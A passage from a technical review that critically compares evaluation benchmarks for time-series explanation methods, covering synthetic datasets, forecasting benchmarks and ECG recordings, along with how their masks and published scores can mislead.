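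The comparison in *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) is more worrying. TimeSAE learns a dictionary of patterns, reconstructs each series from a few of them, and explains a prediction by the patterns it depends on. Oublal and colleagues report that it consistently beats all the other methods on FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV. But they give its AUPRC on FreqShapes as 0.741 ± 0.050, which is below the published scores of TimeX++, TimeX and even Integrated Gradients.

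If both statements are correct, the older methods must have scored much lower in the new runs than in 2023. The figure may also be wrong, since the same paper also reports 0.741 ± 0.05 as TimeSAE's score on ETTh1, an energy dataset. Either way, comparing TimeSAE's figure with the 2023 scores does not give a reliable ranking.

The ±0.050 is a standard deviation over ten random seeds, which gives a standard error of 0.016. If the figure does belong to FreqShapes, that standard error is almost five times the 0.0034 published for TimeX. Some gaps between methods in the main table, such as 0.576 versus 0.573 on SeqComb-UV, may therefore be too small to be meaningful, even though the printed error ranges are tiny.

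### The objection that the evidence stands out

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShapeX* that FreqShapes and similar datasets insert segments with a much higher amplitude than the rest of the series, so the test is close to anomaly detection. An explanation method could score well by highlighting extreme values, without identifying what the classifier uses. In real recordings, the decisive pattern is often inconspicuous. For example, the P and T waves of an ECG are not necessarily higher than the signal around them.

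For FreqShapes this is convincing, and Queen and colleagues themselves call its spikes an "anomaly signal". It is less clear for SeqComb, where a model has to recognise the direction of a trend to classify the series, and amplitude doesn't reveal the direction. But the localisation score depends only on where the trend is, so a method that marks unusual values could still do well if the trends go outside the background's normal range.

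Huang and colleagues also trace the datasets to a paper on shortcut learning that plants conspicuous cues to test whether networks exploit them. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because Queen and colleagues mention shortcut learning as something their datasets should avoid.

The results on LowVar are the best evidence against the objection that the ranking on FreqShapes mainly reflects a preference for spikes. The six methods tested in 2023 finish in the same order on both datasets, except that Integrated Gradients and TimeX swap first and second place. The ranking should have changed much more if the objection were right, because LowVar's planted stretch varies less than the background and a method that looks for spikes should miss it.

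This isn't conclusive, because the stretch in LowVar lies 1.5 above or below zero. As with the bump earlier, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives such values higher scores even if the classifier only computes an average. A simple control would be a map that ranks cells by their distance from the average of the series and ignores the classifier. If that map scored nearly as well as TimeX on one of the datasets, Huang and colleagues would be right about that dataset.

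### The motif datasets

Huang and colleagues built four datasets based on a technique for inserting motifs, which are short recurring patterns. Each dataset has two classes, 10,000 training series and 2,000 test series, and each series has one channel of 800 steps. The class depends on the number of motifs in the two MCC datasets and on the type of motif in the two MTC datasets. Each task has one dataset with motifs as high as the surrounding wave (E, for equal) and one with much higher motifs (H).

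The pairs are an improvement because one can change the amplitude without changing the task. But the count task has two of the problems described earlier. The class with fewer motifs is partly defined by an absence, and the number of motifs may change the variance of the series.

The table gives AUPRC scores for three kinds of classifier. All standard deviations over the five seeds are below 0.008.

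| Classifier and dataset | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ | ShapeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, MCC-E | 0.363 | 0.325 | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
| Transformer, MCC-H | 0.436 | 0.351 | 0.444 | 0.639 | 0.811 |
| CNN, MCC-E | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.261 | 0.318 | 0.620 |
| CNN, MCC-H | 0.410 | 0.402 | 0.311 | 0.196 | 0.810 |
| CNN, MTC-E | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.695 |
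| CNN, MTC-H | 0.353 | 0.330 | 0.232 | 0.117 | 0.679 |
| LSTM, MCC-E | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.742 |
| LSTM, MCC-H | 0.514 | 0.418 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 0.817 |
| LSTM, MTC-E | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.201 | 0.131 | 0.603 |
| LSTM, MTC-H | 0.445 | 0.234 | 0.187 | 0.317 | 0.670 |

The ranking changed on the motif datasets. On the 2023 datasets, TimeX++ was clearly ahead of TimeX, and both were mostly far ahead of Integrated Gradients. On the motif datasets, Integrated Gradients beats both in all eight comparisons with a CNN or an LSTM. With the transformer, the kind of classifier used for the 2023 ranking, TimeX still leads Integrated Gradients narrowly on the count task and clearly on the type task (0.248 against 0.147 at equal amplitude). TimeX++ is no better than TimeX on MCC-E, and CoRTX beats both with 0.476.

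Amplitude only partly explains this. Huang and colleagues note that TimeX and TimeX++ score much lower with the transformer when the motifs don't stand out, and conclude that these methods tend to wrongly mark outliers as evidence. But Integrated Gradients also scores higher on the high version in every pair. ShapeX, which they call stable, gains 0.17 on the count task with the transformer, while TimeX gains 0.07. With the CNN, TimeX++ scores lower on the high version of the count task. Higher motifs are also easier for the classifier to detect, so the maps could improve even if the explanation method doesn't favor large values.

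ShapeX has the highest AUPRC on all four datasets with every classifier, but the test suits it unusually well. It learns a small set of typical shapes and picks out the segments of the series that match them. It then computes a Shapley value for each segment, replacing hidden segments with straight lines, and spreads the value evenly over the segment's time steps. The planted motifs are also whole segments. If a classifier used only the peak of a motif, ShapeX would still mark the whole segment, which would raise its score but make the explanation less accurate.

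ShapeX also learns its shapes from the training labels, not from the classifier. That may be why its score on MCC-H hardly depends on the classifier (0.810 to 0.825, including a fourth classifier, MultiRocket), while the score of Integrated Gradients ranges from 0.339 to 0.514. Huang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but if the four classifiers use different evidence, faithful explanations of them should differ too.

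### Who runs the comparisons

In each of these papers, the method's developers also ran or compiled the comparison, and their method ranked first. TimeX was best on 10 of 12 scores in its own paper, and TimeX++ was best on 9 of 12 in the next paper. This can happen without bad faith, because developers know how to tune their own method, often run the others with default settings, and naturally design datasets around the problem their method is meant to solve.

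Huang and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, TimeX and TimeX++, none of which is their own method, so their results for these three are the closest these papers come to an outside test. These results are also the least favourable to TimeX and TimeX++, but they come from the motif datasets and so can't be used to check the scores on FreqShapes, SeqComb and LowVar. ShapeX handles only one channel so far, which excludes it from SeqComb-MV and LowVar.

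Existing explanation methods would be enough for a useful rerun on the 2023 datasets. Researchers could generate the series once from the public code and train several transformers, CNNs and LSTMs on them with different seeds. They could then apply every explanation method to the same trained classifiers, with the distance-from-average map as a control. SeqComb-MV would be the most informative dataset to start with, because it has the most room for improvement and the largest known difference between classifiers.

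## Simulated data for models that predict at every step or forecast

In all the datasets so far, each series has a single label, but many models produce an output at every time step. A hospital model, for example, may update its estimate of a patient's risk of dying each hour as new measurements arrive. Each output needs its own explanation, because a value that raised the estimate at hour 10 may no longer matter at hour 30. With 3 channels and 200 steps, the output at step t can depend on 3t values, so a full set of explanations contains 60,300 attributions. Most benchmarks reduce this to one mask per series, so their makers must choose which outputs it should explain.

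A model that runs live has not received later values, so the evidence for its output at step t can lie only at step t or earlier. A bidirectional network such as a Bi-LSTM also uses later values, so a mask that excludes them would be wrong for it. Researchers can check a model by changing all values after step t and confirming that the output at step t stays the same.

### A hidden state that selects the deciding channel

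Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced two widely reused datasets, State and Switch-Feature. A State series has 200 steps and three channels, numbered 0 to 2. The generator does the following at each step:

1. Draw a hidden state, 1 or 2, which the model never sees.
2. Draw the three channel values from normal distributions with a variance of 0.8. Their means are 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in state 1, and −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in state 2.
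3. Take the value x of channel 1 in state 1, or of channel 2 in state 2, and set the label to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Channel 0 never affects the label. The mask marks the deciding channel, but only at the moment the state changes. In this invented example, the state changes at step 3:

| Step | State | Channel 0 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Probability of label 1 | Marked cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
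| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 | None |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.77 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 0.14 | Channel 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.25 | None |

Channel 2 determines the label's probability at both step 3 and step 4, but the mask omits it at step 4. This suits FIT, the explanation method from the same paper, which scores a new value by how much of the change in the prediction since the previous step it explains. FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.171 on State, while no other method exceeded 0.041. A map that highlights the deciding channel throughout a state describes the labelling rule correctly, but Tonekaboni and colleagues treat this as an error. They write that gradient and attention methods found the right channel in each state but missed the important time because they kept highlighting the channel afterwards. Much of FIT's lead probably comes from sharing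 the mask's definition of importance.

Anyone rebuilding State should start from the public code rather than the paper. The paper describes transition probabilities that vary over time, but prints a fixed matrix with two identical rows, so the next state wouldn't depend on the current one. That matrix would produce about 36 changes per series, but the published scores suggest fewer marked cells. Methods that rank marked cells no better than chance have an AUPRC of about 0.025, which corresponds to about 15 marked cells out of 600.

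### Evidence for the change of state

A model has to infer the hidden state from the values it receives. The means of channels 1 and 2 each differ by 2.0 between the two states, so the two channels are equally informative about the state. In the example, channel 1's value at step 3 is 20 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, and channel 2's value is 26 times as likely.

Suppose the state changes at 7.5% of steps and an ideal model is almost certain that step 2 is in state 1. Given all three values at step 3, the model would assign a 97% probability to a state change. That probability would fall to 65% without channel 1 and 60% without channel 2. A faithful explanation should therefore highlight both channels, but highlighting channel 1 counts as an error under the mask. Earlier steps also matter, because the model uses them to infer the previous state.

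The state also matters more to accuracy than the value of the deciding channel. A model that always predicts 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is right about 80% of the time. Using the deciding channel's value as well raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, though it changes the predicted probability. A trained network may therefore learn little beyond how to recognise the state.

So the mask should also cover the change of state, at least by marking both channels at that step. The dataset's maker could also leave the steps just before the change out of the score. A cleaner design would add the state as a visible fourth channel and give the deciding channels a mean of zero, so that the output can't be predicted from the state alone. Each output would then depend on only two cells, the current state and the current value of the deciding channel, and the mask would be correct. However,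 this design would no longer test whether an explanation can trace an inference from earlier values.

Switch-Feature has three states, three channels and 100 steps. The values follow smooth random curves. The state has a 0.95 probability of staying the same from one step to the next, so it changes about five times per series. FIT again had the highest AUPRC, 0.159 compared with 0.048 for the next method.

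A model can also predict this dataset's labels fairly well without telling the first and third states apart, even though the rule uses a different channel in each. The deciding channel has a mean of 0.8 in both states and −1.0 in the second, so label 1 is about equally likely in the first and third (69%). About two in five state changes are between these two, and the deciding channel switches each time even if the model's prediction hardly changes.

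### Evidence from earlier steps

Tonekaboni and colleagues also made a simpler dataset called Spike. It has three channels of 80 steps with random spikes. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular channel and stays at 1. The mask marks that spike. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) added a version in which the label changes two steps after the spike.

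Suppose the spike is at step 40, so the label changes at step 42. Some methods alter a value and measure only the change in the output at the same step. The output at step 40 is 0 with or without the spike, so these methods don't detect its effect.

Leung and colleagues' method, WinIT, also measures the effect on later outputs. To measure how much step 40 affects the output at step 42, it replaces the channel's values at steps 40 to 42 with generated ones. This removes the spike, so the output falls from 1 to 0. It then replaces only steps 41 and 42, which leaves the output at 1. WinIT assigns the difference between the two effects, 1, to step 40. For step 39, both replacements remove the spike, so the difference is 0. WinIT averages these differences over a window of outputs to get one attribution per cell.

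The mean rank in the table is the average position of the marked spike when a method sorts all cells by attribution. Augmented occlusion replaces a value with one drawn from the same channel elsewhere in the data.

| Method | AUPRC, Spike | AUPRC, Delayed Spike | Mean rank, Delayed Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 26.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 1.3 |
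| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 167.6 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 3.1 |

A random ranking of the 240 cells would put the spike at about position 120 on average, so FIT does worse than chance. Gradient methods and Dynamask handle the delay because they can trace an output back to earlier inputs.

Integrated Gradients' low score is less clear evidence against the method. Leung and colleagues show that it also highlights later spikes in the same channel, and about 69% of series with a spike in that channel have more than one. Once the second spike has occurred, the spikes are redundant, like the two bumps described earlier. Splitting the credit between them is therefore reasonable, although the mask marks only the first.

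A delay of two steps is also short. WinIT's score levelled off once its window covered three steps, and the main results use a window of ten. Random delays of, say, 5 to 30 steps would be a harder test and would show what happens when the evidence lies outside the window.

On the State dataset, Leung and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.278 for Dynamask, 0.260 for WinIT and 0.230 for FIT. Dynamask's lead depends on how the software draws the precision-recall curve. Its attributions are nearly all 0 or 1, so many cells tie and the curve has few points. Connecting those points with straight lines inflates the area under the curve. Without this interpolation, Dynamask's score falls to 0.038, while the other methods' scores hardly change.

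### Explaining a formula

Because a trained network may ignore the planted evidence, Crabbé and van der Schaar explained a formula instead in their Dynamask paper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reused their two tasks in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, which introduces the ContraLSP method. Each series has 50 channels and 50 steps of mildly correlated noise. At each step, the formula adds the squares of the selected cells and ignores all others. If the selected cells at a step are 1, −2 and 0.5, the output is 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. If a step has no selected cells, the output is 0.

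In Rare-Time, the selected cells cover five consecutive steps on about half of the channels. In Rare-Feature, which Liu and colleagues call Rare-Observation, the selected cells cover five channels during about half of the steps. Each selection makes up roughly 5% of all cells.

The mask describes the model exactly. The formula has no shortcuts, redundant cells or suppressors, so any attribution outside the mask is an error in the explanation method. But the tasks leave out much of what makes networks hard to explain, because the formula has no memory and each cell contributes separately. Methods designed for networks or for predicted probabilities, such as DeepLIFT and FIT, also don't work on it. The tasks are therefore a good check that a method and its software work, but good results on them are weak evidence that the method can explain a trained network.

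The cells that nearly every method selects are correct. On Rare-Time, the area under the precision curve is 1.00 for occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley Value Sampling, and 0.99 for Dynamask. The area under the recall curve varies much more. It is 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for Dynamask, 0.97 for ContraLSP, and 0.88 for ExtremalMask, which learns replacement values together with its mask.

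The higher recall probably doesn't mean that ContraLSP identifies more of the important cells, although Liu and colleagues interpret it that way. If the attributions of a series are scaled so that the highest is 1, the area under the recall curve equals the average attribution of the marked cells. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns each cell the square of its value, which is exactly what the cell adds to the output. Among 125 normally distributed values, the largest square is typically seven or eight times the average square. Perfectly correct attributions would therefore score about 0.13, the same as the published result.

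The recall area is higher when a map gives every marked cell a value near 1. Such a map is useful for seeing which cells the model used, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Liu and colleagues also made a harder version with two groups of series. In one group, the formula adds the selected values before squaring the total, so each cell's effect depends on the others. The two groups also use different cells. On Rare-Time, Dynamask's recall area fell from 0.67 to 0.51 in the harder version, while ContraLSP's fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

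### Different masks for the same data

Liu and colleagues also compared methods on State and Switch-Feature, using a small recurrent network as the model. The table shows the areas under the precision and recall curves.

| Method | State, precision | State, recall | Switch-Feature, precision | Switch-Feature, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
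| FIT | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Dynamask | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| ContraLSP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

These results look very different from those of 2020. In 2020, LIME ranked cells slightly worse than chance on State, but here it has the highest precision. FIT was far ahead in 2020 and now has the second-lowest precision in the table.

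The most likely reason is that the masks differ. Liu and colleagues say only that theirs marks the observations that change the label, but their results imply that it marks many more cells than the changes of state. They report the total entropy of each method's attributions over the marked cells, which cannot exceed 1 bit per cell. One method's total on State is about 34,000 bits, so the mask must mark at least about that many cells. If it marked only the changes of state, about 15 in each of the 1,000 series, it would mark only about 15,000. The mask probably marks the deciding channel at every step.

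If so, a third of all cells are marked, and Dynamask's precision of 0.35 or 0.36 is barely above chance. Its high recall would come from giving high values to nearly every cell.

This mask also suits ContraLSP, which smooths its attributions over time. Without the smoothing component, its precision area on State falls from 0.90 to 0.77. If the mask marked only single moments, smoothing would probably lower the score. Published scores on State are therefore comparable only if they use the same mask, and papers that report new scores should state which cells their mask marks.

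### Forecasts when a cycle repeats

A forecasting model predicts future values instead of a label. Forecasts usually rely partly on repeating patterns, such as higher electricity demand every evening, so the maker of a benchmark has to decide whether earlier evenings count as evidence for the forecast.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, from July 2026, includes a synthetic benchmark that takes a clear position on this. Each series has four channels. The model receives 96 steps and predicts the next 24. Every channel has its own level μ and scale s, and follows this recipe:

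past = μ + s × (cycle + background + z × driver + noise)

future = μ + s × (cycle + z × response + noise)

The cycle repeats every 24 steps and has the same shape in every series. The background is a mixture of waves that appears only in the past. The driver is the planted event, and z switches it on with a probability of one half, separately for each channel. There are three versions:

- **Pulse:** the driver is a bump of six steps, pointing up or down.
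- **Decoy:** a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse appears elsewhere in the same channel.
- **Trend:** the driver is a ramp of 24 steps, and the future depends on its total rise.

The mask marks only the driver. It excludes the level, scale and cycle because they are treated as known context, so a channel without a driver has an empty mask. The copy in the decoy version is also unmarked, even though it helps predict the future.

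The paper uses the benchmark to test IB-Forecast, a forecaster that stores the average cycle and then selects a limited number of short patches to read deviations from it. Given the context, it cannot use anything outside those patches, so the selection is its explanation. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and ExtremalMask are used to explain the same forecaster. PatchDecomp, which adds up contributions from patches, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which has attention weights, explain their own forecasts. The table gives the probability that a marked cell ranks above an unmarked one.

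| Method | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.566 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| TFT | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

IB-Forecast ranks first in every version, but not on every measure. On the pulse data, its precision area is 0.47, compared with 0.76 for PatchDecomp and 0.71 for occlusion. According to the paper, IB-Forecast's training objective tends to make it select extra patches around an event. Patches are also six steps long, so a pulse that can start anywhere usually straddles two of them, and selecting both gives a precision of only 50%.

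The recall area is again a poor guide. On the trend data, random attributions score 0.501, higher than every method, including IB-Forecast at 0.375.

The decoy results depend heavily on how strongly training penalizes reading more input. IB-Forecast selected the copy and scored between 0.09 and 0.36 with a weak penalty, but scored between 0.85 and 0.88 with a stronger one. The explanation was correct even in the low-scoring runs, which scored low because the forecaster used evidence the mask excludes.

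Using the copy isn't necessarily a mistake either, because combining it with the original gives a better estimate of the pulse's height if their noise is independent. Even on the pulse data without a copy, PatchDecomp, which can use the whole input, had about half the squared forecasting error of IB-Forecast (0.16 against 0.30).

The mask leaves out the cycle, which is reasonable for a model that has learned the cycle and receives the time of day as an input. Such a model can predict a normal evening without using the previous ones, and needs only the recent values to detect what is unusual. A model without that input has to infer the time of day from the series, so the earlier peaks are evidence for its prediction. PatchDecomp and TFT don't receive the time of day in this benchmark, so scoring their explanations against the mask would treat correctly highlighting the cycle as an error.

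An experiment with IB-Forecast supports this. Removing the model's stored cycle lowered its score on the pulse data from 0.876 to 0.631, although the data and the mask stayed the same. The score fell because the model needed different evidence and used its limited selection to relearn the cycle.

Level and scale can carry information about a pulse, although the benchmark treats them as neutral. The generator shifts every driver to an average of zero so that the driver can't be inferred from the series' mean. If it does this by subtracting the average over all 96 steps, a pulse of height 4 lowers the other 90 steps by 0.25, which is the leak through rescaling described earlier. The pulse also adds about 0.94 to the variance before scaling, so the measured scale gives some evidence of whether there is a pulse, but not of its direction. The random scale of each channel only partly hides this.

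The maker of a forecasting dataset should state which information is treated as known and give every model that same information. The mask then marks the values that change the forecast when that information is held fixed. If some models don't receive the time as an input, a second mask for the cycle would let researchers score it separately instead of treating it as background.

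## Using real recordings

The programs in the earlier sections can write a mask because they place the evidence in the data, but a recording from a hospital or a factory comes without one. To test explanations on such a recording, researchers can ask experts to mark the evidence, settle for perturbation tests, or insert a pattern of their own.

Real recordings also have features that most simulated backgrounds lack. In an ECG, breathing makes the whole curve drift up and down, muscles add jitter, and the mains supply adds a hum. The channels also depend on one another. Six of the twelve leads come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and four of those six can be calculated from the other two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. One network may use lead III while another gets the same information from leads I and II, so correct explanations of the two networks can look quite different.

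Real recordings can also contain cues that nobody planned. If a hospital recorded its heart patients on one machine and healthy volunteers on another, a classifier could learn to recognise the machine. The maker of a synthetic dataset can look for such a cue in the generator's code, but in real recordings somebody has to suspect the cue before they can check for it.

### The MIT-BIH heartbeats

The papers introducing TimeX, TimeX++ and ShapeX all test their methods on ECGs from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* still uses ECG data in 2026. The MIT-BIH recordings come from 47 people, with 360 measurements per second. The TimeX benchmark cuts them into 92,511 one-second windows, each with a single channel and usually about one heartbeat. The task is to tell normal beats from left and right bundle branch block.

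The mask covers the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the electrical signal spreads through the heart's main chambers. A bundle branch block slows that spread, so the spike becomes wider and often notched.

Huang and colleagues list the dataset as having expert annotation, but the experts provided only the labels. Two cardiologists independently labelled the type of each beat, and neither marked the evidence for it. Software located the QRS complexes, and the benchmark treats each one as the evidence. The mask is therefore based on textbook knowledge about bundle branch block rather than on a judgment about each recording.

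The table gives AUPRC scores for three kinds of classifier. A random ranking would score about 0.10 to 0.15, since a QRS complex lasts roughly a tenth of a second, or a little longer with a block.

| Method | Transformer | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.305 | 0.396 | 0.363 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.460 | 0.373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.495 | 0.504 |
| TimeX | 0.472 | 0.640 | 0.606 |
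| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.673 | 0.651 |
| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.721 |

The explanation methods rank in the same order with all three classifiers, which looks like strong support for the newer methods. On the motif datasets, however, Integrated Gradients beat TimeX and TimeX++ with both the CNN and the LSTM. Liu and colleagues conclude from TimeX++'s improvement over TimeX that it is good at finding the QRS complexes behind the diagnosis.

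But a map can find QRS complexes without explaining the classifier. They are the steepest and usually the tallest part of a heartbeat, and the output of the software that located them for the mask would get a perfect score if submitted as an explanation. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the step in which ShapeX measures how each segment affects the classifier, and instead used the map of where the series matches ShapeX's learned shapes. ShapeX learns those shapes from the training labels, so this map does not involve the classifier. It still scored 0.698, higher than any of the other methods. A high score on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method has described the classifier.

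A low score is hard to interpret too. Bundle branch block usually also changes the T wave, the slower wave after the spike, so correct explanations of a classifier that uses the T wave would lie partly outside the mask. The classifier may also recognise individual people. The test set of 37,004 windows is exactly 40% of the total, which would be unlikely if the split kept each person's windows together, since there are almost 2,000 per person on average. The same people therefore probably appear in both the training and test data. If most of the beats with a block come from a few people, any peculiarity of their heartbeats predicts the label, even if it lies outside the mask.

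The labels are also worth checking. Huang and colleagues describe the task as detecting atrial fibrillation, with two classes, but this is probably a mistake, because the number of windows and several scores match those of the bundle-branch-block task. If their description were correct, the mask would be wrong, because doctors recognise atrial fibrillation by irregular gaps between beats and by the absence of the small wave before each spike. A one-second window rarely contains the three beats needed to compare two gaps.

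Oublal and colleagues also report ECG scores of 0.788 for Integrated Gradients and 0.533 for TimeX. They give almost the same figures for PAM, a dataset of body-sensor recordings that has no mask, so these are probably not localisation scores and don't contradict the table.

Rules like the QRS rule take little effort to apply, because one piece of knowledge covers thousands of recordings. Serramazza and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to multivariate data in which the evidence is known from the domain. That knowledge may be only that certain sensors matter. The fair test is then to add up the attributions on each channel and compare the channels, since a mask over individual time steps would require knowing which steps matter.

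### Evidence marked by experts

Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, asked experts to mark the evidence. They used 8,000 ECGs from the public PTB-XL database to train and test a network that tells normal from abnormal recordings, and it was right 83% of the time. Two experts then diagnosed 20 other recordings without seeing the existing diagnosis or the network's prediction. They marked the parts of the heartbeat they relied on, in windows of at least 25 milliseconds around the QRS complex and 50 milliseconds elsewhere.

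The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two marked areas divided by the sum of their sizes. If an expert and a map each mark 40 time steps and share 20, the coefficient is 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP reached 0.47 on the ordinary ECG, and KernelSHAP and LIME reached 0.42.

The attributions from KernelSHAP and LIME had practically no rank correlation with the experts' marks, so 0.42 is probably close to what a meaningless map would get. Computing a map's overlap with the marks requires a cut-off, and Dobiczek and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best result on the same 20 recordings. A low enough cut-off marks every time step. If the experts marked a share p of the time steps, the Dice coefficient is then 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.43 when p is 27%. Integrated Gradients is therefore only slightly better than no explanation, at least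 on this measure.

They conclude that KernelSHAP and LIME are inadequate for ECGs, but the settings could also be responsible for the poor results. Each recording has 12 × 400 = 4,800 cells, and KernelSHAP used only 100 runs of the network to estimate all their attributions, while LIME used 500. Like the low KernelSHAP scores that Turbé and colleagues reported in 2023, these results are weak evidence of how KernelSHAP performs with enough runs.

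The best result, 0.56, came from summing the attributions over all twelve leads and projecting them onto CineECG, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the electrical signal's path through the heart. The experts had marked CineECG separately, so this score is based on different masks than the 0.47 was. The scores of KernelSHAP and LIME also rose, to 0.46, although their rank correlation stayed near zero, so part of the improvement probably comes from the change of masks.

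Expert annotations also differ from attributions in their units, since an expert marks an interval while an explanation method rates each time step. In a recording with a conduction fault, the expert marked the stretch from about 30 to 100 milliseconds, but the attributions on two leads nearly vanished around 50 milliseconds, where the curve crossed zero. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest vanishing gradients as the cause, but the reason may be simpler. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients always gives a value of zero an attribution of zero, however steep the gradient. The crossing may still matter to the network, for instance because it shows when the curve changes direction.

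Twenty recordings is a small sample, and the paper does not report how closely the two experts agreed with each other. Their agreement would provide a useful upper limit, because a map is unlikely to match the experts better than they match each other.

### A network that uses one lead

Even if experts agreed perfectly, the network might use different evidence. Turbé and colleagues illustrate this with 6,877 ECG recordings from a public competition, which supplied labels for nine heart conditions. After talking to clinicians, they chose to detect right bundle branch block, which is present in 1,857 recordings and absent from 5,020. A classifier that always answered "no" would therefore be right 73% of the time.

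The researchers cleaned each recording by removing slow drift (below about 0.7 hertz) and high-frequency noise such as mains hum. Software then found the peak of every heartbeat and extracted the stretch from 0.35 seconds before the peak to 0.55 seconds after. Averaging these stretches gave one typical beat for each of the twelve leads, and the networks received only these averages.

Averaging removes some of the difficulties of real data. Averaging twelve beats reduces noise that is independent from beat to beat by a factor of about 3.5. The evidence also no longer repeats, so a perturbation test that erases it once erases all of it on that lead. But averaging removes any sign of an irregular rhythm, which would make the data useless for some other diagnoses. Since every peak is at the same time step, a fixed map that highlights the steps around the peak could also match a cardiologist's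 marks without depending on the recording.

Shapley Value Sampling, the best-rated method for the transformer, highlighted a compact region that corresponds to a feature cardiologists look for. The other methods' maps were less compact, and KernelSHAP's had no clear region. The best-rated map is also the basis for the finding, mentioned earlier, that the network relied almost entirely on one lead.

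Suppose a cardiologist marked a criterion on each of three leads, and the marked segments were equally long. A map that highlights only one of the segments would have perfect precision but a recall of one third. The explanation would still be correct if the network doesn't use the other two. It may not have learned to use them because the leads are correlated and one was enough for good accuracy. Turbé and colleagues treat the narrow focus as a finding about the network that could reveal a bias or a spurious correlation. This seems right, because a network that depends on one lead could fail when that electrode is loose.

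However, the evidence for the one-lead claim comes from an explanation, which itself needs testing. A more direct test would replace the other eleven leads with noise, which the networks saw in training, and check whether the prediction stays the same. *Dataset* includes the processed ECGs and the trained networks, so anyone can run this test. If the prediction changed, the cardiologist's mark on the other leads would be a fair objection to the map.

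Agreement with experts supports an explanation most when the network could have used other features and the explanation changes with the features it does use. For example, one could train a second network on ECG recordings that leave out the lead the first network favoured. A good method should then highlight other leads, even though the cardiologist's marks on those leads would be the same.

### Archives without a mask

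Most real datasets have no marks. The UCR archive contains 128 single-channel datasets for time-series classification, on subjects ranging from motion sensors to astronomy. FordA, the car-part dataset mentioned earlier, is one of the best known. It has 3,601 training series and 1,320 test series. Its labels don't show where the anomaly is, so only perturbation tests are possible.

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on all the archive's datasets with fixed-length series, 112 according to their main text and 114 according to the appendix. It replaces the time steps with the lowest attributions first and measures how well the classifier still separates the classes. If the attribution map is good, the important steps are replaced last, so performance should fall slowly. ShapeX had the highest average performance at every level of replacement and came first on more datasets than any other method.

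The breadth of the test shows that the result doesn't depend on one convenient dataset. But removing the lowest-ranked steps tests whether the highlighted part is sufficient for the prediction, while removing the highest-ranked steps first, as Turbé and colleagues do, tests whether the model can do without it. The earlier model, for example, needs only one of two identical bumps. If a map highlights just the first bump, removing everything else leaves the prediction unchanged, and the map looks perfect. Removing the first bump also leaves the prediction unchanged, because the second is still there, and the map looks worthless. Results from the archive support only the claim that the highlighted part is sufficient.

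The test may also favour ShapeX for keeping whole segments, which still look like pieces of a normal series. A method that ranks scattered points highest leaves a series full of gaps, which can confuse the classifier even if those points are the ones it normally uses.

Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PAM, Epilepsy (recordings of brain activity) and Boiler, and reported that TimeX++ did best. Boiler consists of simulated boiler faults, although it is usually grouped with the real-world datasets.

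Without a mask, researchers may judge a few maps by eye, as Huang and colleagues do for PhalangesOutlinesCorrect, a UCR dataset of finger-bone outlines. ShapeX highlights the bone's growth plate, which they call "the true biomechanical determinant of class labels" because it shows how mature the bone is. But the labels in this dataset record whether a program traced the outline correctly, as the name suggests, not the bone's maturity. Tracing may still tend to fail in the highlighted region, but their argument about maturity applies to a different task.

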